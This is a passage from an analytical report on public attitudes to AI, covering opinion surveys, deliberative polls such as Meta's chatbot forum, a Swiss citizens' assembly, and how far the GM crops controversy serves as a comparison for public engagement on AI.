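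Campaigners also complain that warnings of extinction don't lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), three of whom work in communications or policy organisations that want more public involvement in AI, suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and don't see their own lives in stories about the end of humanity. Drawing on earlier evidence and their own message tests, they conclude that messages about losing work, damaged relationships and poor mental health raise concern more readily than such stories.

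The conclusion is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's findings, since their participants also cared most about harms close to them. But it concerns mobilisation as well as concern about AI, and a message test can measure only people's immediate responses. To find out whether a message mobilises people, researchers would have to follow them for months and count how many wrote to a representative, joined a group or went to a meeting.

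### Which opinions have settled

The public's balance of feeling about AI has been the most stable measure. The share who are mainly concerned was within two points of 50 per cent in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Expectations of benefit also held steady. In 2024, 17 per cent expected AI to be good for the country, and in a similar question from 2026 that Wilkins cites, 16 per cent expected it to be good for society. Members of the public in LEAP's sample hardly changed their view of how important AI will be, while experts raised theirs.

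Expectations about specific effects of AI are still changing. The share of Americans who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026, while the share who expected more jobs stayed at 5 per cent, according to Pew's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026). In October 2026, Pew surveyed 5,273 adults and found that views had become more negative during the year. More people worried that AI was moving too fast, and far more expected it to harm the environment and schools (Park, *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, 2026). Young adults accounted for much of the rise in worries about the environment and schools.

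Party differences are the least settled, having reversed within three years. Views on what companies should do also seem unsettled, because they vary a lot with the wording of the question.

Even the stable measures do not prove that opinions are entrenched. People may be giving the same answer each year because they have seen nothing since 2023 to make them feel better about AI. Pew could learn a little more from its existing data by counting how many members of its standing panel changed their answers from one year to the next. If many did, and the changes cancelled out, the steady 50 per cent would be weak evidence of fixed opinions.

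## Citizens' panels and deliberative polls on AI

Deliberative polls can show whether people change their minds about AI after hearing the arguments, which ordinary polls can't. Since 2023, companies, universities and non-profit groups have held several such polls on AI, along with smaller citizens' assemblies. Participants at the best-documented event changed their minds, but less than the raw figures suggest.

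### From invitation to final answers

James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s. The website Democracy Technologies reports that organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, and that it helped change Mongolia's constitution.

A deliberative poll begins with an ordinary survey. For a forum on AI chatbots in October 2023, YouGov interviewed about 4,000 adults in each of Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta, which makes chatbots, sponsored the forum, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, which helped to run it. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a third of the people interviewed were interested in a weekend of online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 took part. Another 1,502 formed a control group, whose members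 were meant to answer the questions twice without discussion in between, and 1,108 of them did so.

Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. They met by video in small groups, where software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members and intervened if anyone was rude. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a session for all participants. The groups did not have to reach a consensus on the proposals. At the end, each participant filled in the questionnaire again.

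Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed took part in the discussions, and all of them had already signed up to take polls. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and say the results apply to each country's general population. But weighting can't correct for traits nobody measured, such as how much a person enjoys debating with strangers.

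### What changed at Meta's forum

The forum asked what principles should guide how chatbots deal with users. One proposal was for chatbots to use a person's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling the person. In the United States, support for this fell from 44 to 34 per cent over the weekend and opposition rose from 36 to 52 per cent. The table shows how the average rating out of ten changed in each country.

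| Country | Change among participants | Change in control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In three of the four countries, people in the control group, who had no discussions, also turned against the proposal. Perhaps the first questionnaire made them think about the issue, or they saw something in the news. More than a third of the American change therefore can't be due to the forum, and the difference between German participants and their control group is too small to distinguish from chance. German participants' opposition to chatbots that pass as human without the user's knowledge also rose by 0.69 points, but the German control group's rose by 0.50 points.

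Chang and colleagues made 144 such comparisons, on 36 questions in each of four countries, and 30 were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. The discussions evidently had some effect, but on most questions it was too small to detect. Spain had eleven significant changes and the United States had four.

Participants also became more positive about AI in general. The share who thought its impact was positive rose from 50 to 54 per cent in the United States and from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain. These are raw changes, so the discussion may not have caused all of them. Many people tried a chatbot for the first time around then, and the share of American participants who had used one rose from 60 to 71 per cent.

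Although participants became less critical in some ways, the share of Americans who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57 to 69 per cent. In GM Nation?, by contrast, people who studied genetic modification became more worried about nearly everything.

On some questions, participants in the forum moved from a general preference to a workable rule. Hardly anyone thought a chatbot should never tell users that it is a machine. But the share of Americans who wanted a reminder with every answer fell from 34 to 19 per cent, as people came to prefer occasional reminders or a single notice at sign-up. An ordinary poll on whether chatbots should identify themselves would not show this change.

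### Together or apart

Chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together in their views, but men and women did not always do so. In Brazil, the gap between men and women on whether chatbots should be humanlike grew from 7 to 14 percentage points. In Spain, the gap on romantic relationships with chatbots shrank from 19 to 12 points, mostly because women moved towards men's position, but many of the smaller gaps grew.

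Chang and colleagues compare participants by gender, age, education and chatbot use, but not by party or values. The forum therefore doesn't test Kahan's prediction that balanced information drives people with different values apart. Such a test would be useful in the United States, where Democrats and Republicans have begun to diverge on AI.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that gathers public views on AI, brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to decide what would count as political bias in an AI system. Its *Democracy and AI* reports more than 70 per cent consensus across the political groups. This is encouraging, but the organisation gives no figures from before the discussion, so the groups may have already agreed before it.

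### A citizens' assembly in Switzerland

A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and longer than a deliberative poll, and its members have to agree on a text. In November 2025, the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held an assembly with the University of Geneva for French-speaking Switzerland. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 people chosen at random by the national statistics office. Of these, 734 completed a survey and 177 volunteered for four days of meetings. The organisers drew 40 members from the volunteers by a lottery that gave under-represented groups better odds.

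The lottery corrected some imbalances better than others. University graduates made up 44 per cent of those who answered the survey, 49 per cent of the volunteers and 38 per cent of the members. People on the political right made up 11 per cent of those who answered, but only three of the 37 members who stated their politics (about 8 per cent).

Members spent the first day learning about AI, then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They summed up their view of AI as "good servant, bad master". They wanted a federal AI office, help for people who have to change careers, labels for work made by humans, stronger copyright, and freedom for everyone to decide whether to use AI.

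We can't tell from this how much the members changed their minds, because the percentages in the EPFL report come from the survey before the assembly, in which 37 per cent of respondents felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31 per cent felt negative. The proposals show what 40 people could agree on. An agreed text may not show that some members disliked parts of it, but a minister can act on it more easily than on a table of averages.

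In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Larger forums in 2025

Meta held another forum in October 2024 on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. In November 2025 it joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a third forum, also on agents. Stanford recruited 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before it acted. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reaches similar conclusions. Neither summary reports how far opinion moved or names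 a product that changed as a result.

The Collective Intelligence Project reaches many more people through its Global Dialogues. In 2025 it held six rounds with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries, using AI to translate and help run the discussions. Its funders include Google.org and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. On one question, 58 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Without answers from before the dialogue, it is impossible to tell how discussion affected that figure.

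The organisation that ran the dialogues says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to decide what to test in AI systems. If this is true, the dialogues have had more practical influence than most such exercises, but the organisation doesn't identify a particular test that came from a participant's suggestion.

### What people keep asking for

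*What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) reviews earlier, mostly British research, including 14 surveys and nine deliberative exercises. It was written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies data and AI. Across these studies, people asked for independent regulators with real power, explanations of decisions made by AI, and a way to appeal against them. They trusted private companies less than other organisations to develop or regulate AI, and they wanted a say in decisions that affect their daily lives.

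People also distinguished between uses. One member of a citizens' council on biometric technologies such as face recognition saw little wrong with using them to withdraw money from a bank, but was much less comfortable with the police using them to identify people in the street.

Participants in the later events made many of the same requests. Those in Meta's forums wanted to give consent before a chatbot used their data, and to approve an agent's important actions. The wider public may want a say somewhat less than these participants did, because people who give up a weekend to discuss policy probably care more about having influence.

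None of these requests depends on knowing when AGI will arrive. Someone who loses a welfare payment because of an AI system's mistake needs a way to appeal, whether AI research speeds up next year or stalls. This partly answers the worry that early engagement requires the public to judge effects that even experts can't foresee.

### Nelson's proposal

Most of these events were single exercises that ended when the sponsor had its results. In 2025 the sociologist Alondra Nelson proposed a more permanent approach for AI in the journal *Science*, modelled on the Human Genome Project, which in the 1990s set aside money for research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* lists the proposal's four principles: ethical research as part of the technical work, steady funding, rigorous evidence and community engagement, which is central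 to the plan. Nelson's reasons for urgency include wrongful arrests after face recognition errors and chatbots that gave bad therapy.

Steady funding would help with a recurring problem in these cases, since a permanent programme could go back to the same people or hold a new panel when the technology changes. The genome project's funders could reserve part of a budget they controlled, but private companies pay for much of AI development, so a government would have to persuade or force them to contribute, or pay for the programme itself.

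According to Making Science Public, another difficulty is that some of the most important choices in AI, such as what a system should optimise, are mathematical, and most people can't follow the mathematics. The post describes this as a special obstacle for AI because people can picture gene editing as snipping DNA but can't easily picture how an AI system learns.

Citizens' panels may need less technical knowledge than it seems. Suppose a council uses AI to decide which benefit claims to investigate. One version finds 90 of every 100 false claims, but wrongly investigates 30 honest people in the poorest district and 10 in the richest. Another finds 80, and wrongly investigates 12 in each of those districts. A panel could choose between them without knowing how engineers trained either one, but it would have to rely on the engineers to say whether any other versions were available.

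### Who chooses the questions

Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, and the agenda covered how chatbots should behave. Participants could say whether a chatbot should flirt or tell offensive jokes. The proposals did not cover whether companies were developing AI too quickly or who should profit from it.

An independent advisory committee checked the forum's briefing materials, and participants could put their own questions to the experts. These safeguards make it harder to slant the discussion of a proposal, but they don't let participants replace the proposal with another. The Swiss members chose their own issues, and several of these, such as careers, copyright and the role of the state, went well beyond the design of chatbots. Organisers who want to know what worries people can also let participants choose the issues, though the results may be less useful to an engineer who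 must soon decide how long a chatbot should keep its records.

### What companies do with the answers

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. A company might do this to learn something, or to look accountable without changing what it does. According to Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes*, OpenAI described its programme as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it.

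In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to collect principles from about 1,000 Americans, and tried them out on an AI model. In some areas the model's answers were less biased than those of Anthropic's standard model. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, treats this as proof that the public can improve an AI system. But a small internal team wrote the new "constitution" for Anthropic's model Claude that appeared in January 2026. According to Landemore, the team consulted outside experts and the model, but not the public. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of consulting people. Landemore, who advised that programme, says that it led to nothing on the scale of OpenAI's reach.

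*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes such projects more generously, as initial steps. They may be, and a company that runs a trial with 1,000 people has not promised to keep doing it. A better test of sincerity would be whether the company promises in advance to answer every recommendation publicly and explain each refusal. Participants and journalists could then check whether it kept that promise.

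### Small groups and a fast-moving technology

Meta's forum included 393 Americans, too few to cause a detectable change in a national poll even if all of them had changed their minds. Organisers can reply that they want to learn from a sample what the public would think if everyone had time to study the subject, not to change national opinion.

Some deliberative polls have samples too small to estimate public opinion precisely. In October 2025, Stanford held one on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). Even if the Coloradans were a random sample, the margin of error on their answers would be about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for the national group.

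The reply also falls short of what Berg wanted, because an accurate estimate of what informed citizens would think doesn't make anyone else better informed. People might even resent it if a government acted on the views of participants who changed their minds in discussions that nobody else took part in.

Speed is another problem. Stanford published the results of the October 2023 forum in April 2024, and a government-run assembly can take longer. Landemore proposes starting with the quickest step, in which AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and produce a draft of shared principles within months. Live online discussions would then revise the draft, and citizens' assemblies around the world could later replace the draft if there was time.

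Part of this is clearly feasible, because in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a week. But a private conversation with a chatbot isn't deliberation, because participants don't hear each other's arguments. Landemore also admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity, and that the models summarising their answers may understate moral differences between cultures. The companies would also control those models, so the earlier worry about who chooses the questions would apply to who summarises the answers.

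Panels can also cope with the speed of AI development by choosing questions that stay relevant for longer. Participants discussed chatbots in 2023 and AI agents in 2025, and both times they wanted to know when they were dealing with a machine and to control what it did with their data. Advice about a particular product might have been out of date before Stanford could publish it.

### Whether the changes last

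None of these events has been shown to have a lasting effect on its participants. Chang and colleagues compare answers from before the 2023 forum with answers from a single survey after it. The Collective Intelligence Project planned to follow the same people over time, starting in 2026. Some members of the People's Panel on AI, which the campaign group Connected by Data convened beside Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, went on to work with the research project Public Voices in AI. Their involvement shows continued interest but doesn't measure their opinions.

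Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for a "Citizens' Track" in the United Nations talks on AI, partly to reduce polarisation. The lack of follow-up makes it hard to show that public involvement would have this effect, because researchers would need evidence that groups with opposing views moved closer together and were still closer months later.

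But Berg also wanted people to remain open to argument, so lasting opinions alone would not be enough to support him. Many people who had no opinion formed one at Meta's forum. In Germany, for example, the share of participants who didn't know whether chatbots made for amusement should be unpredictable fell from 19 to 5 per cent. Chang and colleagues also report that some participants became more confident in their initial views. If Druckman and Bolsen are right that people interpret new facts to suit their existing opinions, some participants may have left the forum better informed but harder to persuade.

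## How far the comparison with GM crops fits AI

Many people who want public engagement on AI cite the dispute over GM crops as their reason, as Berg did in 2009. Others use it to argue that opposition to AI will fade, or that campaigners can stop a technology they distrust. These arguments conflict partly because AI differs from GM crops and partly because people remember different parts of the GM dispute.

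### Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy

The comparison goes back at least to the replies to Bill Joy's essay, which warned of technologies that copy themselves and escape control. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accuse Joy of tunnel vision. They argue that forecasters assume a technology will develop in a straight line and leave out the governments, courts, markets and protesters that can slow or redirect it.

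*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) gives examples of forecasts that failed in this way. In 1974 experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. In the eighteenth century Thomas Malthus calculated that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up.

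Their clearest example was GM food. In the late 1990s the biotechnology companies seemed unstoppable, but they soon faced consumer boycotts and protests over patents, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. One supporter told The New York Times that food biotechnology was dead.

The example supports part of their argument, since nobody could have predicted Europe's moratorium by studying the biology of soya. But food biotechnology still spread in the United States, where the AI researcher Oren Etzioni notes in GeekWire that weedkiller-resistant varieties grew from 17 per cent of soya land in 1997 to 96 per cent in 2025. Americans also had courts, markets and protesters, but these did very little to change the technology's course. The example shows that a society can stop a technology, but not how often this happens.

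GM food is also a poor answer to Joy's main fear, that a small group could build a weapon, because a boycott only works against a company that needs customers. Brown and Duguid answer this fear separately, arguing that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, which people can change, for example by disconnecting an infected computer. Another part of their reply is now outdated, because it relied on the fact that machines in 2000 could not learn in any significant way or hold a real conversation.

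Nine years before Berg's remark, Brown and Duguid advised the planners of nanotechnology to "consult and educate the public early on". In the 2000 version, they recommended that supporters of GM food focus on "educating people" about costs and benefits, which fits the deficit model. In the 2001 version, they instead recommended "engaging public discussion" about them, which lets people respond.

### McLean's remark and later uses

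British scientists began comparing AI with GM crops well before ChatGPT. The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence risks GM-style public backlash, experts warn* (2017) reported fears about private ownership, lost jobs and weak oversight. The physicist Jim Al-Khalili gave a similar warning in 2018, shortly before becoming president of the British Science Association. According to City AM's *Top scientist warns that artificial intelligence could suffer a ‘backlash’*, Al-Khalili thought AI might not reach its potential in Britain without greater transparency.

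Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, compared AI with GM crops before a committee of MPs on 5 July 2023. The government was planning an international summit on AI safety, and McLean hoped the agenda would include "public acceptability". When Dawn Butler, one of the MPs, asked what that meant, McLean replied, "Do you remember what happened with GM crops? Let's not do that again" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *The work of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser*, 2023).

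McLean didn't say which part of the episode to avoid, and the MPs drew different conclusions. Butler replied that people had to feel safe, and that the government's light-touch plans for regulating AI would not achieve this. Stephen Metcalfe wanted the public to have "an active role" instead of leaving the matter to academics, experts and luminaries. But within a few sentences he had shifted to the need to explain AI so that people would accept it, saying that people do not trust what they do not understand and that their distrust could damage AI's economic benefits.

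Tony Blair was prime minister during GM Nation?, and his institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) treats GM crops as a warning about lost benefits. It blames negative public perceptions for keeping the market for GM products small in many countries, although these products could help relieve hunger and malnutrition.

Etzioni expects the protest against AI-written text to fade as the protest against GM food did, because most people can't tell the difference, the product is cheap, and a worried minority can look for labelled alternatives. A campaigner in Bioneers' *The Illusion of Control* sees the campaigns against GM food as a victory that built "healthy doubt" among the public, and as a model for responding to AI.

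Etzioni is mostly right about American farms, but he goes too far when he applies the same account to Europe. He relies on European surveys that used different questions in different years, and European farmers still grow almost no GM crops. The campaigner could point to Europe as a success but would find it harder to explain the spread of GM soya in America.

### Preventing a backlash or sharing control

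People who cite GM crops often confuse two lessons. One is to avoid a backlash that blocks a useful technology, and the other is to let the public shape the technology. Either lesson may lead an organisation to hold a citizens' panel, but how the organisation should respond to the panel's views depends on which lesson it is following.

Suppose a hospital wants to use AI to decide which patients see a doctor first. The system does well in trials, but a panel of patients asks that anyone be able to insist on a human decision, which would halve the hospital's expected savings. A manager who only wants to prevent a backlash will ask how many people would protest if the hospital refused. If hardly anyone would, the manager can refuse and explain the system better in a leaflet. A manager who thinks patients should shape the system has a reason to agree even if nobody would protest. If the panel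 rejected the system altogether, only the first manager would have to consider the consultation a failure.

Companies have an interest in avoiding a backlash. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, in which the company warns that governments might restrict or prohibit AI if people think it significantly disrupts society. Investors need to know about this risk whether or not the public's objections are reasonable.

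Advertising is one response to public opposition. After British shoppers turned against Monsanto's soya, the company ran a publicity campaign that got it into trouble with environmental activists and industry watchdogs, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Monsanto’s public relations stumbles partly responsible for GMOs bad reputation* (2017). When AI companies launched their own campaigns in July 2026, Wilkins thought they might be too little and far too late.

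Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic was among the advertisers, doubted that marketing would work. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei blamed a crisis of trust that began decades ago and said that promising to cure cancer had become a cliché, so AI companies would have to cure it. A cure might well end the backlash, but it would give the public no more say over what Anthropic builds next.

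A backlash can also be a way for the public to influence policy. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) observes that public alarm about new technologies has historically led to demands for government intervention. Someone who thinks AI needs stricter rules may therefore welcome the backlash that SpaceX warns its investors about.

Giving people influence early might also prevent conflict. *Regulating Gene-Edited Crops* (Kuzma, 2018) lists a lack of openness to citizens' concerns among the failings that made the public lose trust in the first GM crops. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Trust on the line* contrasts those crops with Britain's 2023 law on gene editing, and says that public engagement on edited farm animals played a pivotal role in the law's design. This is better evidence that engagement influenced the law than that it prevented conflict, because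 ministers had still not introduced the rules that would allow edited animals onto farms, and shoppers had nothing to accept or reject.

### Benefits, choice and ownership

Shoppers saw little benefit in GM crops, and the companies did little to show them any. Roxi Beck of the Center for Food Integrity, quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Biotech industry aims to avoid backlash from GMO-wary consumers* (2020), recalls that the industry explained the benefits to farmers but did not realise it also had to think about shoppers.

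AI differs from GM crops for the people who choose to use it. A Tony Blair Institute poll of 3,727 British adults in mid-2025 found that more than half had used generative AI in the past year. Among weekly users, 26 per cent saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56 per cent of non-users. Some of this gap probably exists because people who already trust AI are more willing to use it, as the institute acknowledges.

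Many people also encounter AI without choosing to, such as when an employer uses software to screen job applications. The employer saves money, and a rejected applicant may never learn that AI was involved. British shoppers were in much the same position with GM soya in 1996. The GM comparison therefore fits screening software much better than it fits a chatbot.

People are more favourable to medical uses of both biotechnology and AI. The Sentience Institute found that support for medical biotechnology is consistently higher than support for biotechnology in food, and British surveys find that people appreciate the use of AI to assess cancer risk.

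AI is harder to avoid than GM food, because no shop can remove AI from its customers' lives the way British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their food. Etzioni cites a survey in which 61 per cent of American consumers wanted to turn off the AI summaries in their search results. In Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), a 20-year-old student says she has to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicts with her ethics.

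Opponents have more power over data centres. They blocked or delayed 48 projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, and developers cancelled a record number in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) quotes analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who call public resistance "a binding constraint" on AI. Town councils now have some of the power that supermarkets had over GM food. Supermarkets gave their customers what they wanted by removing GM soya, but a town that refuses a data centre is still affected by AI running elsewhere.

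Ownership is concentrated in both cases. Etzioni, who thinks most fears about GM crops were exaggerated, concedes that a few companies came to dominate the seed market. The most advanced AI models need so much data and computing power that few organisations can build them. But people who distrusted Monsanto had seldom bought anything from it directly, while many people who distrust AI companies use their products every day.

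### Speed and reversal

GM crops and AI both spread quickly. At a meeting of the APPG on Science and Technology in Agriculture, a group of British parliamentarians, the chairman called GM the most rapidly adopted crop technology on record, though its adopters were farmers. British farmers had not begun to grow GM crops commercially when the dispute started, so the government could still decide whether to allow it. By contrast, more than half of British adults had used AI within three years of ChatGPT's release.

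Britain's public debate about GM crops was about whether to start growing them. People already depend on AI, so a debate about it has to cover how to redirect it, which changes what the debate can achieve. *AI is already here* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) argues that societies rarely negotiate the terms of a technology before it becomes part of daily life, and that citizens can voice their views without having any influence.

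It is less clear whether GM crops or AI would be easier to reverse. Shops took GM food off their shelves within about a year, but the crops were harder to recall. According to Brown and Duguid, a GM maize called StarLink earned its maker less than $1 million in licences, then cost it hundreds of millions when it contaminated other maize. NECSI's *Response to review by Trevor Charles re precautionary principle*, written by researchers on complex systems, argues that GM organisms released around the world could cause damage with no natural boundary. Etzioni replies that none of the predicted catastrophes happened and that people managed the contamination.

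An AI company can switch off a model on its own computers faster than a farmer can clear a field, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. A firm that dismissed its bookkeepers can't quickly rehire them either. Organisers of a public debate could ask people which of these steps they would want to be able to undo, as Collingridge's remedies suggest.

### Experts who issue the warnings

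GM crops and AI differ most in how much experts agree. In later surveys most scientists considered GM food safe, so a worried shopper who trusted scientists had a clear answer. AI experts are more hopeful than the public on average, but they disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and some of the most alarming warnings come from people who build AI. Someone worried about AI can therefore find eminent researchers who share the fear and others who think it absurd.

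Scientists seemed less united about GM crops at the time than they do in later surveys. A farmer who took part in the British government's GM trials recalls in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Britain's new Labor government signals it will move forward legislation* (2024) that very few publicly funded scientists defended the technology. The farmer also claims that some exaggerated its theoretical risks in the hope of research money, and that ministers contradicted one another. The farmer supports GM crops and may be unfair about the scientists' motives, but the Pusztai affair also gave the public reason to think that experts disagreed.

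AI experts might come to agree in the same way as evidence accumulates, but AI keeps changing. Twenty years of people eating the same soya is good evidence about that soya, but a year of people safely using one AI model is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

McLean told the MPs in 2023 that people normally expect engineers to know exactly what their product will and won't be able to do, but that the latest AI models had turned out more capable than their builders expected. The committee's chairman, Greg Clark, asked about a government adviser's warning that within two years AI models could be dangerous enough to kill many people. McLean neither endorsed nor rejected the warning. She supported a focus on safety, provided that it did not get in the way of putting AI to use. Most scientists would have given a direct answer to the same kind of question about GM food.

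Warnings from producers also make people suspicious. Kayser-Bril (2026) points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that cigarette companies cast doubt on the harm they caused in the 1950s, whereas AI companies talk constantly about future dangers. Krugman argues in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* that companies claimed AI would quickly transform the economy in order to impress investors and frighten businesses into buying it, and only later noticed that they had frightened everyone else. The AI researcher Andrew Ng also blames the companies' hype about danger for public distrust in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*. Amodei denies that such warnings are the main cause of the public's mood.

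A warning about AI can be true even if the company issuing it profits from it. Many academics with no product to sell also think the danger is serious, so the companies' motives can't settle whether it is. But those motives do affect whom people believe, and someone who takes every warning for a sales pitch may ignore a real one.

### Engagement without an agreed message

Experts disagree about AI's largest risks, so an information campaign has no message about them that all experts would accept. Organisers can still explain the disagreement honestly and ask the public questions on which AI researchers have no special authority, such as how much risk is worth taking.

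Suppose a government is deciding whether to delay a powerful AI system by a year for tests that would certainly reveal any dangerous flaw. Some experts put the chance that the system would otherwise cause a disaster at 1 in 1,000, and others at 1 in 20. A citizens' panel can't tell who is right, but it can judge how many times worse the disaster would be than a year without the system. If its members weigh only the expected losses, they should want the delay when the probability of disaster multiplied by this number is more than 1.

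| How much worse the disaster is than the delay | If the chance is 1 in 1,000 | If the chance is 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.01, so don't delay | 0.5, so don't delay |
| 100 times | 0.1, so don't delay | 5, so delay |
| 5,000 times | 5, so delay | 250, so delay |

The experts' disagreement changes the decision only if the panel answers "100 times". If it answers 10 or 5,000, the government can tell which decision fits the panel's values even if the experts still disagree. Real panel members would disagree with one another, and some would refuse to compare deaths with delays. But the example shows that the public can contribute value judgments as well as guesses about the technology.

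When experts disagree, their audience may still split, as it did in Kahan's research on nanotechnology. If the worried experts on a panel all seemed to be Democrats, Republicans might dismiss them. Organisers could reduce this risk by inviting worried and unworried experts from both parties.

More information alone is unlikely to be enough. In Ipsos' 2025 survey of British attitudes to science, *The application of science*, people felt relatively well informed about AI but remained divided, as they were over GM crops. While 33 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 36 per cent thought the opposite. The survey also found that 55 per cent were confident that scientists thoroughly consider the risks of new technologies, down from 69 per cent in 2019. People who doubt this may find scientists more believable when they disagree openly than when they all offer reassurance.

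### Why the comparison still helps

Defenders of the comparison can accept all these differences and still argue that the main lesson of GM crops is about ownership, responsibility and choice rather than safety. Europeans still had questions about all three after the food was proven safe, and proving that a chatbot is safe won't settle those questions for AI.

Trust in government seems to affect public attitudes to both GM crops and AI. The Manila Times (2026) notes that people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden are far more excited about AI than Americans are. At least half of respondents in each of those countries trust their government to do what is right, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. A comparison with four selected countries doesn't establish that trust is the cause, but Britain's experience after BSE also suggests that trust matters.

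The comparison also suggests steps people can take before the experts agree. An employer can tell applicants when AI has screened them and let them request a human review. Vermont's labels on GM food suggest that people may become less hostile when they know what they are getting. Even if they don't, the option of a human review would still help applicants whom the software wrongly rejected.

### Why it can mislead

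People who cite GM crops as a mistake to avoid usually assume that the technology was safe and the public was wrong to fear it. Nobody can yet assume this about the most advanced AI. An official determined to prevent another GM dispute has a reason to reassure the public, but if the warnings about AI are right, reassuring people could be a much worse mistake than alarming them.

The BSE crisis is a better guide than GM crops to the danger of reassuring people about AI too early, because ministers reassured people about BSE before they had good enough evidence. An official who remembers only GM crops may repeat that mistake while trying to avoid a backlash.

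Recombinant DNA also resembles AI more closely than GM crops do in one respect, because in both fields the scientists doing the work raised the alarm. Issues in Science and Technology reports that groups of residents in Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other American cities examined the federal safety rules for themselves, as Cambridge did. But biologists could test their fears directly, whereas AI researchers have no comparable test for systems that nobody has built yet.
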